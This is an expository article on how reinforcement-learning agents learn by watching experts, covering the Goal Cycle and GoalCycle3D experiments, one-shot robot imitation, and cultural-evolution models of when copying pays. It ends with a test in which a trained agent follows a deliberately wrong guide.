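It is also unclear what transferred. *Social learning in goal navigation tasks* (2020), a post about earlier work in the same project, points out that a successful observer might have learned a rule as simple as "follow a blue agent". That rule would work wherever experts walk to goals. Following it would still count as adapting to an unfamiliar environment by using others, but the observer would be no better at finding its own way through a maze.

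In another test, Ndousse and colleagues added two randomly moving agents to the Maze alongside the experts. The observers still did better than the agents they were compared with, which shows that the observers didn't follow just anything that moved. The test doesn't show how they told the experts from the random agents.

### How observers lost their solo skill

Observers that always trained with experts came to depend on them. Ndousse and colleagues tested one successful observer alone at intervals. At first it learned to solve the three-goal game by exploring for itself. After about 500,000 episodes it began to rely on the experts, and its score with them kept rising while its score alone fell. When the experts were missing, it didn't explore, which was safe given the high penalty but earned little.

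None of the solo agents learned to find the order, even though they had the same prediction loss, so training beside experts had helped this observer learn a skill that it could use alone. Further training in the same conditions then weakened that skill.

The researchers took the observer as it was after about 500,000 episodes and continued training it, now alone in 75 per cent of episodes and with experts in the other 25 per cent. It could still solve the three-goal game alone, and did better there than agents that had only trained alone. With experts present, it did about as well as the observer that always had them, both in the original game and with four goals.

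The mixture is better described as preventing the loss than repairing it, because the observer could still solve the task alone when the switch came. The same mixture might not help an observer that had already stopped exploring. The published result comes from a single seed, and Ndousse and colleagues did not explore other mixtures in depth. The solo agents that the observer outperformed had a return of 1, which is a low standard.

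Still, this is the clearest evidence in the paper that agents can learn a skill by watching experts and then use it without them. Borsa and colleagues had also ended their agents' reliance on an expert by gradually hiding it, but their agents could usually learn the task alone anyway, whereas agents that faced Goal Cycle's full penalty alone never learned to solve it.

The observer learns from the mixture to handle episodes with experts throughout and episodes with none. No training episode requires it to watch an expert, lose sight of it and continue from memory. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* therefore describes these agents as lacking recall within an episode and generalising only across a limited range of tasks. The published version says they show no generalisation across tasks, which is hard to reconcile with their results in Four Rooms and Maze.

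### How much depends on the game

Ndousse and colleagues designed Goal Cycle to encourage social learning, and their results show how much the design matters. Observers that trained without the penalty learned to manage alone. When the researchers gave them four goals and new experts, these observers did about as badly as the three-goal experts.

The project's earlier experiments, described in *Social learning in goal navigation tasks*, used grids full of random obstacles. Agents had to find a goal and were then moved to a random place to start again. Over five trials, beginners with two experts learned no better than beginners alone, because they could solve the task by themselves and were seldom close enough to an expert to see much of what it did. In Goal Cycle, by contrast, a beginner quickly learns to walk to a first goal, where experts also pass by.

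In another early experiment, the experts could see the goals but the observer could not. An ordinary PPO agent with memory learned to follow the experts reliably, apparently without any prediction loss, because following them was its only way to find the goals. It never became as good as the experts. So social learning doesn't always require a prediction loss. In these experiments, observers needed one when they could see the goals and the experts differed from them only in skill.

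The same post distinguishes between building in a bias towards a behaviour and finding that the behaviour emerges without one. A result with a built-in bias shows that the bias is sufficient in that setting. If ordinary agents develop the behaviour unaided, it is more likely to appear wherever the environment has the same structure. The Goal Cycle experiments relied mostly on built-in biases. The observers got no reward for copying, but they were trained with a loss chosen to make them represent other agents, colours marked success, and a penalty made exploring alone unattractive.

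The colours are probably the hardest of these to reproduce outside a game. Ndousse and colleagues leave the problem of judging other agents without such cues to future work.

All of the tasks also involve navigation, where following an expert can be enough. It would not be enough for a robot learning to load a dishwasher. Ndousse and colleagues leave manipulation tasks, experts with different goals and groups of experts with different strategies to future work. Ye and colleagues later found that agents trained with the same kind of auxiliary loss did not benefit from watching experts in a larger survival game with many kinds of task.

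## Can an agent watch a new task once and then do it alone?

Bhoopchand and colleagues trained agents to carry on from memory after losing sight of an expert, which the Goal Cycle observers never had to do. They used a three-dimensional version of the game. With its weights fixed, their best agent followed an expert round a route it had never seen, and kept going round it after the expert had left. To learn to do this, it needed more than a billion steps of training alongside experts that already knew every route.

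### A hidden route in three dimensions

The game, GoalCycle3D, takes place in a square world between 16 and 37 metres wide, with bumpy ground, pillars to walk round and barriers to jump over. An agent must visit coloured spheres in a hidden order. It earns 1 point for the first sphere it enters and for each later one that follows the order, and loses 1 point for a wrong one. Each episode lasts 1,800 steps and starts with the spheres in new random places.

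The order counts in both directions, so going round the right loop backwards earns just as much. With $n$ spheres, the chance of guessing a correct order is

$$\frac{2}{(n-1)!}$$

which is one in three for four spheres and one in 12 for five. With three spheres every order would be correct, so the researchers always used at least four.

The agent senses its surroundings with a simulated laser scanner. Its 196 rays point in all directions, and each returns the type and distance of the first object it hits, plus the colour if the object is a sphere. The agent also receives its own last reward. The scan doesn't show how well other players are doing, unlike in Goal Cycle, where colours marked successful agents.

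### Measuring what the observer keeps

To find out how much an observer gains from an expert, the researchers run the same task three times. The expert is visible throughout the first run, disappears halfway through the second and is absent from the third. If $E$ is the expert's score and $A_{\text{full}}$, $A_{\text{half}}$ and $A_{\text{solo}}$ are the observer's scores in the three runs, the cultural transmission score is

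$$\text{CT} = \frac{1}{E}\left(\frac{A_{\text{full}} + A_{\text{half}}}{2} - A_{\text{solo}}\right)$$

This is the difference between the observer's average score in the two runs with the expert and its score alone, divided by the expert's score. The table shows four invented observers with an expert that scores 20, or about five laps in a game with four spheres.

| Observer | Expert present throughout | Expert leaves halfway | Expert absent | CT |
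|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the task alone | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Follows but remembers nothing | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Follows imperfectly and remembers most of the route | 18 | 16 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Follows and remembers perfectly | 20 | 20 | 0 | 1 |

The two observers in the middle behave quite differently but get the same result:

$$\tfrac{1}{20}\left(\tfrac{20+10}{2} - 0\right) = \tfrac{15}{20} = 0.75$$

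$$\tfrac{1}{20}\left(\tfrac{18+16}{2} - 2\right) = \tfrac{15}{20} = 0.75$$

The study's 2022 preprint, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, warns that CT does not separate these cases well. The score earned after the expert leaves would separate them. The pure follower earns nothing in that half of the episode, while the other observer earns about 7, assuming it collects half of its 18 points before the expert leaves.

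A CT near zero is also ambiguous, because the observer may have learned nothing or may not need the expert. Ye and colleagues later got values between −0.06 and −0.01 in their survival game, where agents that couldn't see the expert already did almost as well as the expert.

### Five ingredients and what happened without them

Bhoopchand and colleagues combined reinforcement learning with five ingredients: a memory, an expert, expert dropout, a loss for tracking the expert's position, and tasks that vary automatically. They removed each ingredient in turn to see what it contributed, and trained every version with ten random seeds.

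The agent's memory is an LSTM with 512 units. When the researchers replaced it with a network of the same size that carried nothing from one step to the next, the agent scored zero. An agent needs memory to continue alone, but this one didn't even learn to follow the expert. Borsa and colleagues had trained memoryless networks to follow an expert on a map, so perhaps the agent failed here because the expert kept disappearing during training.

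The expert was a bot that the researchers had programmed with the correct order. Agents that trained without an expert also scored zero. They learned to avoid the spheres, although the first sphere they touched would always have earned them a reward of 1.

Expert dropout makes the bot vanish from the observer's scan and reappear at random. If $e_t$ is 1 when the expert is visible and 0 when it is hidden, then

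$$e_{t+1} = \begin{cases} 1 - e_t & \text{with probability } p \\ e_t & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases}$$

In the most ambitious training run, $p$ started at 20/1800, which gives about 20 switches per episode, with an average of 90 steps between them. An agent that only follows the expert gains nothing from it while it is hidden, but one that remembers the route can keep collecting rewards. Agents that always had the expert in view learned faster at first but ended with a lower CT, because they couldn't carry on once the expert had gone.

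The position-tracking loss, which the researchers call an attention loss, trains the network to say where the other player is. From its memory $h_t$ and its action $a_t$, the network predicts the expert's position relative to its own, $\hat d_t = f(h_t, a_t)$, and training reduces the error

$$L^{\text{pos}} = \lVert \hat d_t - d_t \rVert_1$$

where $d_t$ is the true relative position and the error adds up the differences along the three axes. Suppose the expert is 3 metres ahead and 1 metre to the left. If the network places it 2 metres straight ahead, the error is $1 + 1 = 2$. The loss is zero while the expert is hidden. It has ten times the weight of the objective that trains the policy, and without it the agents ignored the expert and scored zero.

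Ndousse and colleagues had trained their network to predict its entire next view. In the preprint, predicting the expert's current position worked better than predicting a past or future one. A single step changes little in a detailed three-dimensional simulation, so predicting the expert's next position is nearly the same task as predicting its current one.

The last component, automatic domain randomisation, gradually widens the range of tasks. It controls seven settings: the size of the world, two measures of its bumpiness, the density of two kinds of obstacle, the expert's speed and the dropout probability. Training starts with narrow ranges. The system regularly measures CT on tasks at the edge of each range, then widens the range if the average is above 0.85 and narrows it if the average is below 0.75. World size starts at 20 metres and changes by 1 metre at a time. CT is a better guide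 than the ordinary score because even a perfect agent scores lower in a bigger world.

The upper threshold is sensibly placed. An agent that matches the expert only by following it has a CT of 0.75, which is too low to trigger harder tasks, and to trigger them it must also remember something.

The researchers compared this automatic schedule with two simpler ones in worlds with obstacles. Agents that faced the hardest settings from the start hardly learned. According to the preprint, agents that trained on a random mixture of easy and hard settings reached only half the CT of those with the automatic schedule. But in small, empty worlds, agents learned to follow and remember without any such schedule.

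Bhoopchand and colleagues call these ingredients a minimal set. Their tests support this for GoalCycle3D, where removing any one of them seriously hurt performance in at least some worlds. The tests don't rule out other ingredients that could work instead, such as the gentler penalty for mistakes that Ndousse and colleagues used to get agents to learn the original game alone.

### From following to independence

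One training run without the automatic schedule shows how the ability developed. The agent played with four spheres in an empty world 20 metres wide (16 in the preprint). At first it learned to move about and explore, and its score barely rose. It then began to follow the expert, and CT climbed to 0.75. Next it learned to remember the route while the expert was hidden, and CT approached 1. Finally it learned to work out the route without the expert, so CT fell towards 0 while its score kept rising.

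By the end, the agent was testing possible orders and keeping to the one that worked. It also did better than the bot, which always walked through the centre of each sphere even though touching the edge was enough.

Four spheres form only three different loops, and an agent that remembers its results can find the right one by experimenting, with at most one mistake. Suppose it starts at A and tries B. If B is wrong, B must be opposite A, so the loop is A, C, B, D. If B is right, the agent tries C. If C is also right, the loop is A, B, C, D. If C is wrong, the loop is A, B, D, C. An expert can therefore save the agent at most one mistake, so the agent has little reason to keep depending on the expert.

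Agents that trained alone never discovered this. The researchers conclude that learning to follow helped the agent learn to experiment. A plausible reason is that following brings reward from the spheres, so the agent keeps visiting them instead of learning to stay away. This explanation also fits the Goal Cycle observer, which learned to solve the task alone after training beside experts. But the four stages come from one run, which the researchers chose as representative, and they did not study the last stage further.

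The researchers didn't want this last stage, because they were trying to build an agent that learns from others and this one had stopped needing to. When they let the world grow from 16 to 37 metres as the agent improved, CT stayed above 0.7 after its initial rise and the agent didn't become independent, because the harder tasks kept the expert's knowledge valuable.

### New worlds and a human expert

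The researchers trained their best agent with all seven settings varying, which took more than 300 hours at about 4 million steps an hour, according to the supplement by Bhoopchand and colleagues. That is at least 1.2 billion steps, or roughly 670,000 episodes. The agent can learn a new route from a few laps only because it has practised learning routes so many times.

They then froze the agent's weights and tested it on tasks they had kept out of training, with a person's demonstrations in place of the bot's. A member of the team who knew the correct order had played each task alone. The researchers replayed that person's recorded movements as another player in the world, and let the agent and the recorded player pass through each other. To the agent, this looks much like a live expert, since it sees another body moving and gets no labels or actions. But the recorded player can't wait for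 the agent, go back for it or get out of its way.

In empty worlds with four spheres, the agent reached a CT of 0.85. This is a good result because the best agents trained only with five spheres and had not played this game. The score was lower on held-out tasks with five spheres. The published paper gives the width of the empty test worlds as 20 metres, but its supplement describes every test world as 32 metres wide, larger than any in training. If the paper is right, the empty worlds tested the agent with a new kind of expert and a different number of spheres, but not in a larger space.

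An agent could score 0.85 without remembering. A pure follower that outscored the expert by 13 per cent would get 0.85, the same as an agent with scores of 18, 16 and 0 beside an expert scoring 20. So the researchers also tested memory directly, by dividing a long episode into ten parts of 900 steps and showing the expert only in the first. The agent continued to do well for several of the later parts, whether the expert was a bot or the recorded human, although no training episode had lasted longer than two parts. A version trained without expert dropout failed as soon as the expert left.

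Another set of tests varied the world and the game. A bot was present for the first 900 steps and absent for the next 900, and the researchers divided the agent's total score by the bot's score in the first half. An agent that follows perfectly but remembers nothing gets 1, and one that also remembers perfectly gets 2. The agent remembered every type of five-sphere route perfectly, including routes that crossed themselves. It also remembered well with four spheres, and with six when the route didn't cross itself. When six-sphere routes did cross themselves, it could still follow perfectly but remembered less.

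Memory also degraded first in difficult terrain. In the preprint's tests combining the roughest, largest worlds with the densest obstacles, the result dropped below 1, meaning the agent followed almost perfectly but retained nothing. One lap takes longer in a big world, and training had adjusted the memory over stretches of only 800 steps. The researchers suggest that longer stretches, a larger memory and more training might all help.

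The agent could still learn when the researchers added noise to the expert bot's movements, although it had never seen a noisy expert in training. It learned and remembered the route until the noise exceeded 30 per cent. At 50 per cent, it could still succeed while the bot was there to follow. Presumably moderate noise makes the bot's path untidy without changing the order in which it visits the spheres.

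### Does the agent copy what it saw?

An agent might do better beside an expert without learning anything from it. It could treat the presence of another player as a signal to start exploring. To rule this out, Bhoopchand and colleagues borrowed the two-option test from animal research, where scientists have used it since a 1965 study of budgerigars. Half of the animals see a demonstrator solve a problem in one way, and the other half see a demonstrator solve it in another, equally good way. If each group tends to use the method it saw, the animals must have learned it from the demonstrator.

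GoalCycle3D suits this test because each loop works in both directions. The researchers had the expert go clockwise in some episodes and anticlockwise in others, then counted which way the agent went. Every correct lap the agent completed in 1,000 trials matched the expert's direction. An agent that had worked out the loop for itself would have had no reason to prefer that direction, so this is very strong evidence that the information came from the expert. The test counted only correct, completed laps, so it does not measure how often the agent succeeded.

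The researchers call this imitation, which they define as copying body movements, but they measured the order in which the agent visits the spheres. In terms of the animal studies described earlier, an observer could pass by learning which places matter and in what sequence, even if it moved differently from the expert. The agent and the bot also have the same kind of body and available movements, so the agent doesn't have to translate between an arm and a gripper.

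The tests also don't show whether the agent remembers a path through space or the order of the colours, such as yellow after blue. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest testing this by moving the spheres to new places when the expert disappears, while keeping the order the same. An agent that remembered the colours would adjust, while one that remembered a path would walk to the wrong places.

It's unclear whether the agent remembers the expert's route or its own. It follows the expert round, entering the spheres and collecting the rewards itself, so it has already done the task several times by the time the expert leaves. The direction test doesn't show which route it remembers, because the agent's own laps go the same way as the expert's. A stricter test of learning by observation would make the agent watch from behind a window and let it move only after the expert had gone. The office robot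 would be in a situation closer to this if it saw people using the bins from across the room.

The agent also copies mistakes. When the bot walked a wrong route and then disappeared, the agent kept repeating that route. The researchers attribute this to the agent's training, in which every expert was nearly perfect, so it never had to learn when not to copy one.

### A neuron that signals the expert's presence

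Keeping track of whether the expert is present would help an agent continue from memory at the right moment. To look for this information in the LSTM, Bhoopchand and colleagues ran the trained agent for 200 episodes and recorded the 512 values in its memory at each step. They then trained a simple classifier to tell from those values whether the expert was visible. The classifier learned how much weight to give each value.

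A very small number of values, which the researchers call social neurons, received more than 90 per cent of the weight. In the examples they plotted, a social neuron's activity changed sharply in size or sign when the expert disappeared. The classifier still detected the expert reliably when the researchers replaced all the other values with random ones. In agents trained without the position-tracking loss, no value received enough weight to count as a social neuron, and the classifier was much less accurate.

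This supports the idea that the loss works by making the network represent the other player. It is weaker evidence of how the agent chooses what to do, because the researchers changed the values fed into the classifier, not those that controlled the agent. To show that the agent uses a social neuron to switch between following and remembering, they would have to alter the neuron during play and see whether the agent's behaviour changed.

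They also found a neuron that became active whenever the agent was inside a sphere, with or without an expert, and even when entering the sphere brought no reward.

### Learning without demonstrations?

The preprint's title accurately describes the agent as learning "without human data", since recordings of a person appear only in the tests. But the agent did have demonstrations in the everyday sense, because a bot that knew the correct route was available throughout training and performed it repeatedly over hundreds of thousands of episodes. This wasn't behavioural cloning, because the agent never received the bot's actions, but somebody still had to write a program that could do the task. According to the preprint, such a program is not usually available in more challenging settings.

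The position-tracking loss also helped the agents. The simulator supplied the expert's exact position at every step, which an agent with only its own scanner would have had to work out. Bhoopchand and colleagues write that the skill may be "learned purely from individual reward", given a few helpful biases. In their main experiments, the agents learned nothing from reward without the bias towards tracking the expert.

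The training system also had to be able to hide the expert bot at will, and to run matched episodes with and without it to calculate CT and adjust the difficulty. This much control over the expert is easier to get in a simulator than in a real workplace such as an office.

The researchers also assume that the goals are all visible, the correct order stays the same throughout an episode, episodes are fairly short, no action is irreversible and nothing requires fine control of movement. They expect similar methods to work for other tasks that repeat a sequence of choices, and give cooking as an example. But cooking breaks several of these assumptions. Overcooking an egg can't be undone, and cracking one takes careful handling. Sorting rubbish is closer to GoalCycle3D, if the robot already knows how to pick up a bottle.

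### One demonstration for a robot

Robotics researchers have since made progress on handling objects after a single demonstration, mostly using recordings instead of an expert in the same room. *HOST* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets a two-armed robot attempt a new task after one video of a person doing it. The system's weights stay fixed. At each stage, it estimates how far the robot has got through the task in the video. It then predicts what the robot's cameras should see next and works out the movements that would produce those images.

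HOST deals with a problem that GoalCycle3D avoids, which is that a person's hands look and move differently from a robot's grippers. On new tasks, with 20 attempts at each, the robot succeeded 62 per cent of the time on average, 43 percentage points more than with the best competing method given the same video. The best system fine-tuned on 50 robot demonstrations of each task reached 56 per cent. Acquiring a skill took HOST 29 seconds on average, compared with at least four hours for collecting the 50 demonstrations and fine-tuning. HOST also preserved the robot's existing skills, which fine-tuning damaged.

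Training was again extensive: Chen and colleagues used 193,462 recorded robot trajectories from 229 tasks, then 5,847 human videos that they matched with robot trajectories of the same tasks. The robot can also refer to the video while it works, so it doesn't have to remember the demonstration as the agent in GoalCycle3D did. The person in the video is deliberately demonstrating one chosen task. HOST is therefore a strong form of one-shot imitation, and evidence that a system with fixed weights can turn what it sees a person do into skilled movement. It doesn't show that a robot could decide for itself whom to watch, or notice when a useful demonstration had begun.

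Other recent systems give the robot even more than a video. *ICLR* (2026) describes the common approach, in which the robot receives recorded states, often along with the actions taken, and predicts its own actions directly from them. One such method uses camera images, the robot's own joint positions and the commands that a human operator sent by remote control. In a cluttered scene, the same actions can serve different purposes, so a robot that matches them may still do the wrong thing.

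A demonstration can also fail to help. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) cites work from the same year in which a large language model chose a robot's actions directly, and showing the model one demonstration produced no overall improvement. The paper notes that existing methods present the demonstration once, at the beginning, although its own agent makes tens or hundreds of decisions in an episode. It therefore treats choosing which part to show, and when, as a separate problem.

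*World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (2026) adds practice after the demonstration. Its agent writes a "task memory" from one demonstration, attempts the same task, and revises the memory after each attempt until it succeeds repeatedly. It then moves to other versions of the task. When it fails on one, a separate reviewing process receives an accurate diagnosis and proposes a change, which the system keeps only if it makes the agent succeed on that version. Practice ends when enough recent first attempts have worked, after which the memory no longer changes.

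The acting part of this system receives only what a real robot would see, but the reviewer's diagnoses are privileged information, much as the expert's exact position was in GoalCycle3D. The GoalCycle3D agent practised learning from others for hundreds of thousands of episodes and could then use a new route immediately, while this agent has to rehearse each new task before it can do it alone.

Recent studies that place an expert in the same environment as the learner have been smaller in scale or less successful. Keßler and colleagues simulated learners that also carried on without their expert, but these learners had a built-in rule for copying and first spent ten episodes with the expert.

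## When should an agent copy, and what if the other agent is wrong?

The GoalCycle3D agent repeated a wrong route as readily as a right one, because the experts in its training were almost never wrong. An agent that watches ordinary people and machines has to be more selective. Anthropologists and biologists studied when copying is useful long before anyone trained artificial agents to copy. One of their best-known results is that copying may not benefit a population.

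### Why copying may bring no overall gain

Kameda and Nakanishi note in *Does social/cultural learning increase human adaptability?* that people often take the benefits of copying for granted, because copying provides useful information and spares the learner trial and error. Rogers (1988) tested this idea in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* on an imaginary species called the snerdwump.

Snerdwumps choose between two behaviours, one of which suits the current state of their environment. The right behaviour earns 1 and the wrong one loses 1. Individual learners investigate and always find the right behaviour. If investigating reduces their payoff by 0.3, they earn 0.7. Copiers avoid this reduction by adopting the behaviour of a random member of the previous generation. Suppose the environment's state also has a 0.1 chance of being redrawn at random in each generation. After a redraw, a behaviour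 from before it is as likely to be wrong as right, so it earns 0 on average.

When copiers are rare, almost everyone they copy is an individual learner who had the right behaviour one generation ago. That behaviour is still good with probability 0.9, so copiers earn 0.9 on average and become more common. But they then increasingly copy other copiers, whose information is older. If a share $p$ of the population copies, the information a copier receives is $\tau$ generations old with probability $p^{\tau-1}(1-p)$, and it is still good with probability $0.9^\tau$. A copier's average payoff is therefore

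$$\sum_{\tau=1}^{\infty} p^{\tau-1}(1-p)\,0.9^{\tau} = \frac{0.9\,(1-p)}{1-0.9\,p}$$

| Share of copiers | Copier earns | Individual learner earns | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| 74% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Copiers stop spreading when they make up about 74 per cent of the population, because copiers and non-copiers then do equally well. Everyone earns 0.7, the same as if nobody copied.

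The population does best when slightly under half of it copies. Copying spreads past that point because each new copier still benefits, even though it makes everyone's information a little older. This is the free-riding seen in Goal Cycle, on a larger scale. The review *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* describes a similar prediction from economics, that people who can learn from others' exploration will explore less than is best for the group. Experiments with people have given mixed results.

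A fleet of office robots could have the same problem. If most of them learn where to put rubbish by watching other robots, few will notice when the office changes its bins.

Rogers showed that copying can spread without making a population better off, not that copying is useless. If human culture is beneficial, something missing from the model must explain why. One possible explanation is a very stable environment, but for 90 per cent of snerdwumps to copy and 95 per cent to behave correctly, the environment could change only about once in 162 generations. Rogers also listed several features that the model leaves out. For example, successful snerdwumps are no more likely than others to be copied, and no snerdwump decides whether to copy based on how good the available information is.

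### Copy first, then check

*Critical Social Learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007) proposed a learner that copies first and investigates for itself only if the copied behaviour turns out to be wrong.

Suppose all snerdwumps did this. The whole previous generation would have had the right behaviour, so a copy would be wrong only if the state had changed since. The chance of that is 0.05, because half of the fresh draws give the same state as before. A critical learner would pay the 0.3 only one time in 20 and earn

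$$1 - 0.05 \times 0.3 = 0.985$$

on average, compared with 0.7 for individual learners.

This assumes that a critical learner can tell whether a behaviour is wrong without reducing its own payoff. If every check reduced that payoff by 0.285 or more, critical learners would do no better than individual learners. The value of selective copying therefore depends on how much easier it is to recognise a good behaviour than to find one. An office robot can check easily if the bins have readable labels, but hardly at all if the only evidence comes from a recycling plant weeks later.

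*Model 18*, a tutorial that simulates both theories, makes individual learning less reliable, so that investigating finds the right behaviour only half the time and carries a penalty of 0.2. Critical learners still take over almost the entire population. Unlike pure copiers, they do better as they become more common, because each one that corrects a mistake leaves a better example for the next generation.

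### Why copying won a tournament

Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2010), in *Why Copy Others?*, invited people to submit strategies to a computer tournament and received 104 entries. The agents lived in a changing world with 100 possible behaviours, some much more rewarding than others. In each round an agent made one of three moves:

- INNOVATE taught it a random new behaviour and how much that behaviour paid.
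- OBSERVE showed it a behaviour that another agent was using, with an estimate of the payoff that could be wrong.
- EXPLOIT used a behaviour it already knew, and was the only move that earned anything.

Copying (OBSERVE) took one round, the same as individual learning (INNOVATE), but strategies that relied heavily on copying were still very successful. The winner, *discountmachine*, used OBSERVE for nearly all its learning and gave less weight to older information.

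Copying did well because agents usually used the best behaviour they knew, so an observer could learn a good behaviour in a single move. Suppose payoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A random new behaviour is worth 0.5 on average. An agent that uses the best of three random behaviours is using one worth 0.75 on average, and the best of nine is worth 0.9.

Rogers's copiers had no such help, because each snerdwump had only one behaviour to show. In the tournament, an agent could also switch when its favourite behaviour stopped earning rewards, so observers saw less outdated information. A real observer can't always count on either advantage. For example, a driver may have chosen a route because it is the best way to somewhere the observer isn't going.

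*The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* describes a later tournament that added a fourth move, REFINE, for improving a behaviour the agent already knows. All the moves gave agents information about payoffs, whereas an implicit social learner gets this information only about itself.

### Can agents learn when to copy?

The tournament's entrants wrote their own strategies, but in the search game mentioned earlier, Ha and Jeong trained a neural network to find one. A group of 100 agents looked for good solutions among the 32,768 possible strings of 15 zeros and ones. Each digit's effect on the payoff depended on several other digits, so a small change could make a good solution much worse. At each of 200 steps, an agent saw the solutions and payoffs of three others. It also saw how common each solution was and how it ranked, but had to learn what these numbers meant. Each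 agent's reward was its own payoff.

The network began by choosing at random. After about 1,500 rounds of training it was copying the most common solution, and after about 2,500 it was copying the best one. Finally it learned to copy the best solution it saw only if that was better than its own, and otherwise to search at random. The trained agents had an average payoff of 83.03, while the best of 12 existing rules averaged 77.54. That rule used the same strategy, so most of the improvement probably came from finer adjustments.

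The random search is surprising, because an agent with a good solution is unlikely to find a better one by searching randomly. But if all the agents only copied, they would find nothing new. In Rogers's model, free riders can spread at the expense of individual learners. Here all 100 agents used the same network, so if it had learned to leave exploring to others, no agent would have explored. Separately trained agents might not settle on the same rule.

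The network also adjusted how exactly it copied. When the landscape changed every 50 steps, agents matched each digit of the best solution about 99.4 per cent of the time. On a smoother landscape with twice as many steps, they did so 92.7 per cent of the time. If these rates applied independently to all 15 digits, the first group would copy the whole solution perfectly 92 per cent of the time and the second only 32 per cent. Each network did better than the other in the conditions it had trained for. Copying errors can be useful when agents have time to benefit from the new solutions they produce.

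Seeing everyone's payoffs helped the agents a lot. Without the rankings, they needed far more training to reach their final strategy. *Learning Together, Better, Faster* (Barfuss, Tittel and Mann, 2026) studies learners that saw only what another agent did. The world was in one of two states, A or B, and an agent earned 1 for choosing the matching action and lost 1 otherwise. Each agent received its own strong or weak signal of the state. One of the two agents, chosen at random each time, acted first, and the other saw its choice.

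The agents learned to copy when they were uncertain. When the first agent's choice conflicted with the second agent's signal, the second agent copied the choice if its signal was weak and trusted the signal if it was strong.

At a moderate noise level in Barfuss and colleagues' model, a weak signal is right 61 per cent of the time and a strong one 82 per cent. An agent that goes by its signal alone is right 69 per cent of the time, so its choice is better evidence than a weak signal but worse than a strong one. A second agent that copies this choice when its own signal is weak, and otherwise follows its own signal, is right 74 per cent of the time. Since each agent goes second half the time, average reward rises from 0.38 to 0.43, or about 13 per cent. The largest gain they found was 14 per cent, with slightly more noise.

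When one state was more common, the learners learned more complicated rules, such as copying only when a weak signal pointed to the rarer state. If the signals were also very noisy, the first agent learned to ignore them and always choose the common state. Its choice then revealed nothing about the actual state, so watching it had no benefit.

Agents can learn these rules quickly. Barfuss and colleagues compared learners with a perfect internal model of their world to learners with only their own experience. In pairs, learners with a model settled on a final strategy about twice as fast as they did alone, while learners without one took about twice as long. Both slowed down sharply near the noise levels at which the best rule changed. But most of the extra time went on small final improvements. Pairs without a model took about as long as a lone learner to get close to the lone learner's final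 reward.

The doubled speed depends partly on how the study counts time and reward. In a pair, each agent earns a reward only once every two moves, so the researchers doubled those rewards and assumed that waiting carries no penalty. In their equations, a larger reward also produces a larger change in strategy, so much of the speed-up may come from this adjustment rather than from what the agents learn from each other. The equations also describe idealised learners with two possible actions, not neural networks that have to pick out an expert in an image.

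General reward learning may explain some human copying too. Researchers have documented at least 26 human strategies for learning from others, such as copying the majority or successful people. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* argues that one simple reward-learning mechanism can account for key parts of this collection.

### Learning from agents that are not experts

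Copying when uncertain works well if the other agent has the same goal and is reasonably competent. *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning* (Mirzaei, Shariatpanahi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for an observer that can't assume either. The task is a multi-armed bandit in which the observer sees the other agents' choices but not their rewards, and some of those agents may have different goals.

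The observer keeps track of two things. From its own rewards, it calculates $\pi^{\text{own}}(a)$, the probability that option $a$ is the best one for it. From each agent $k$'s recent choices, it estimates $\hat\pi^k(a)$, how often that agent chooses $a$. It then gives the agent a score:

$$Z_k = \sum_a \pi^{\text{own}}(a)\,\big[\hat\pi^k(a)\big]^{1/c}$$

The constant $c$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the observer's own experience. An agent gets a high score if it chooses consistently and its choices look good given that experience. The observer scores itself the same way and follows the agent with the highest score. If that is another agent, the observer combines that agent's apparent policy with its own beliefs.

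Suppose there are three options and $c = 0.5$. Agent K chooses the first option 90 per cent of the time, agent L chooses the third 90 per cent of the time, and each splits its remaining choices equally. At first the observer gives the options probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of being best. After more trials, the probabilities change to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8.

| Candidate | Score at first | Score later |
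|---|---|---|
| Agent K | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Agent L | 0.16 | 0.65 |
| An agent that chooses at random | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| The observer itself | 0.16 | 0.51 |

The observer starts by following K, which happens to agree with the observer's early guess. As the observer learns from its rewards that the third option is better, it switches to L. Neither K nor L has changed, and nobody has told the observer which one is the expert.

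Mirzaei and colleagues tested the method mostly with ten options, the best of which paid off 90 per cent of the time. When the only other agent chose at random or always picked the worst option, the observer quickly switched to learning on its own and lost little. It also did better than a good lone learner when it watched agents that were still learning, even if their learning methods were weaker. When one agent started out perfect and became random over 1,000 trials, while a second did the reverse, the observer changed which one it followed.

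Because of this caution, the new method can't follow an expert from the first trial. It needs some experience of its own before it can recognise one. An earlier method that is optimistic about other agents' choices generally did better than the new one when a perfect expert was present, but it did very badly when the only other agent was a bad one.

The method also avoids much of what makes implicit social learning hard, because the observer sees exactly which option each agent chooses, knows how to choose the same one and gets a reward after every trial. Only one agent in the group learns from the others, so the tests don't show what would happen if every agent used the method. Mirzaei and colleagues add that their observer ignores bad agents, although those agents' choices could show it what to avoid.

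### An agent that followed the wrong guide

The GoalCycle3D agent also received its own rewards as it went along, so in principle it could have used them to judge its guide. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested whether it did by pairing the trained agent with an "anti-expert", a bot that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following the bot even as it lost points, and did far worse than an agent that moved at random.

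With five spheres, an anti-expert can get every move wrong. If the correct loop is A, B, C, D, E, it can go round A, C, E, B, D. An agent that follows it earns 1 at the first sphere and loses 1 at each sphere after that, so after ten more visits it has −9. An agent that picked each next sphere at random would average about −1, because some of its moves would be right by chance. An agent that knows the anti-expert is always wrong can still use it as a guide, because the only loop that avoids all of the anti-expert's moves is the correct one. In the test with two fruits, the observers that Borsa and colleagues trained learned to use an expert in much the same way, by taking the fruit it didn't want.

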